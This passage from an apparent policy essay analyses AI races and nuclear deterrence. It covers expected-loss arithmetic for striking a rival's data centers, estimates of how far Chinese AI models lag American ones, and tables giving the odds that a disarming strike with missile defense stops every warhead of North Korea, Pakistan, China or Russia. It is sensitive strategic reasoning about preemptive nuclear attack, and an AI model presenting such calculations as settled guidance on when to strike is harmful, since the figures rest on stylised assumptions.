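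Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival's AI will end its independence, which it counts as a loss of 100. Attacking the rival's data centers would halve that chance but carry a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, which it counts as a loss of 200. Waiting has an expected loss of 30. Attacking has an expected loss of 33.5, with 20 from nuclear war and 13.5 from losing independence, so the government should wait. If it raises its estimate from 30 to 50 percent, the expected loss is 50 from waiting and 42.5 from attacking. Attacking becomes the better choice above about 36 percent, so a higher estimate can change the decision even if the rival's weapons stay the same.

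Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about China being first to develop artificial general intelligence. Participants' beliefs about the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered responses that might destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity were inclined to recommend acting against its AI progress. An exercise is weak evidence about what a president would do, but a president would face the same uncertainty with more at stake.

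Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is when nobody knows how close a rival is, so faster and more open progress could reduce miscalculation. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed leads states and companies to neglect safety and security. A government trying to restore its deterrent needs information about the leading state and time to respond, and a fast race would give it less time.

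### How far behind is China?

By the available measurements, the best Chinese models are about two to eight months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a single index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that a public American model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

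Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for attacking or protecting a command network. The Decoder reports that American government testers judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as good as GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier, and said the gap was widening. DeepSeek itself put its lag at three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks the gap may be growing, because American companies are using AI to develop their next models faster.

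These figures all compare public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A lag measured in months also leaves out how many chips a state has to run its models. Delaney warns that even with identical models, China might be unable to compete because it has less computing power.

Part of China's progress also depends on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China achieves with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If Washington closed those routes, the gap could widen.

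### How many warheads would land?

A leader could combine a strike with missile defense. If 10 percent of warheads survive the strike and 20 percent of those get through the defenses, each warhead has a 2 percent chance of landing. If their fates are independent, the chance that none of *N* warheads lands is 0.98^*N*, which is about 36 percent for 50 warheads and about five in a million for 600. To have a 95 percent chance that none of 50 lands, the leader would need about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one.

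The table applies the same assumptions to four stockpiles. The last column is for a much better strike, one that destroys 99 percent of warheads. It shows the share of surviving warheads that defenses would have to stop for a 95 percent chance that none lands.

| State | Warheads | Average landing | Chance none lands | Interception rate needed after a 99 percent strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 60 | 1.2 | 30 percent | 91.5 percent |
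| Pakistan | 170 | 3.4 | 3 percent | 97 percent |
| China | 620 | 12 | About 4 in a million | 99.2 percent |
| Russia | 4,400 | 88 | Practically zero | 99.9 percent |

Counting a defender's whole stockpile overstates its strength, because many warheads are in storage or on missiles that cannot reach the attacker. Pakistan's longest-range missile flies about 2,750 kilometers, so it threatens India but not the United States. North Korea may not have a working warhead for an intercontinental missile. However, the attacker's weapons might all share a flaw, and that risk would limit the attacker's chance of success even against a small arsenal.

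An attacker willing to lose one city would succeed if no more than one warhead landed. The chance of that is 66 percent against North Korea, 14 percent against Pakistan and about one in 20,000 against China. In the discussion under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author points out that a government less concerned about its own civilians could act on a smaller technological lead.

**North Korea** is the easiest of the four to disarm and has little AI of its own. It can copy open-weight models but has few chips to run them on. Assembling its other 30 warheads would cut the chance that no warhead lands from 30 to 16 percent, which would probably strengthen its deterrent more than a better model would. It also has its artillery and its treaties with China and Russia.

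**Pakistan** also depends on foreign AI, most likely from China. India, its most likely attacker, is not far ahead of it in AI. But India's lead could grow if the United States shared its best military systems with India, so Pakistan also has to watch AI development among India's partners.

**China** has fewer warheads than Russia, but according to the essay it is the hardest of these states to disarm, because its own AI industry gives it a good chance of noticing a threat and responding.

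According to the essay, **Russia** has practically no ability to compete in AI. But its arsenal leaves the leader the least room for error. Even if Russia learned of a new threat late, the leader would have to build far more to exploit the delay. Over a decade or more, Russia would probably need Chinese models and chips to keep up.

### What would count as rough parity?

If parity means AI about as good as the leader's, only China comes close among these four states. But parity seems neither necessary nor sufficient for deterring an attack. North Korea has stayed safe from invasion for two decades with technology far behind America's, and equal AI would not protect a state that kept all its missiles in a few known silos.

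*Rough parity* is more usefully defined as a gap small enough for the lagging state to restore its ability to retaliate before the leader can remove it. In the terms used earlier, *n* + *r* must be no greater than *B*. AI affects all three quantities, since it can help a state detect a threat, respond to it or build it. Arsenals, geography, factories and patrons also affect them.

A lagging state may need quite modest technology to adapt. It has to find and repair flaws in its own command network, recognize what the leader is building, and hide or add weapons faster than the leader can find and stop them. Its missiles can be decades old as long as they survive and their crews receive the order to fire.

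How far behind a state can safely fall depends on how fast the leader can build a disarming force. If that takes three years, China's lag of a few months leaves plenty of time to respond, and a state several years behind might manage with decoys and more warheads. If a sudden jump in AI let the leader do it in six months, a seven-month lag could be too long. Satellites and interceptors are unlikely to be ready that quickly because they require factories, tests and launches. These requirements would do much less to slow a cyberattack or software that finds launchers in images the leader already collects.

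Rough parity in this sense protects only the ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could overwhelm its rivals by other means while their deterrents still worked. A state that fell years behind might keep its missiles but be unable to protect its power grid, exports or conventional forces.
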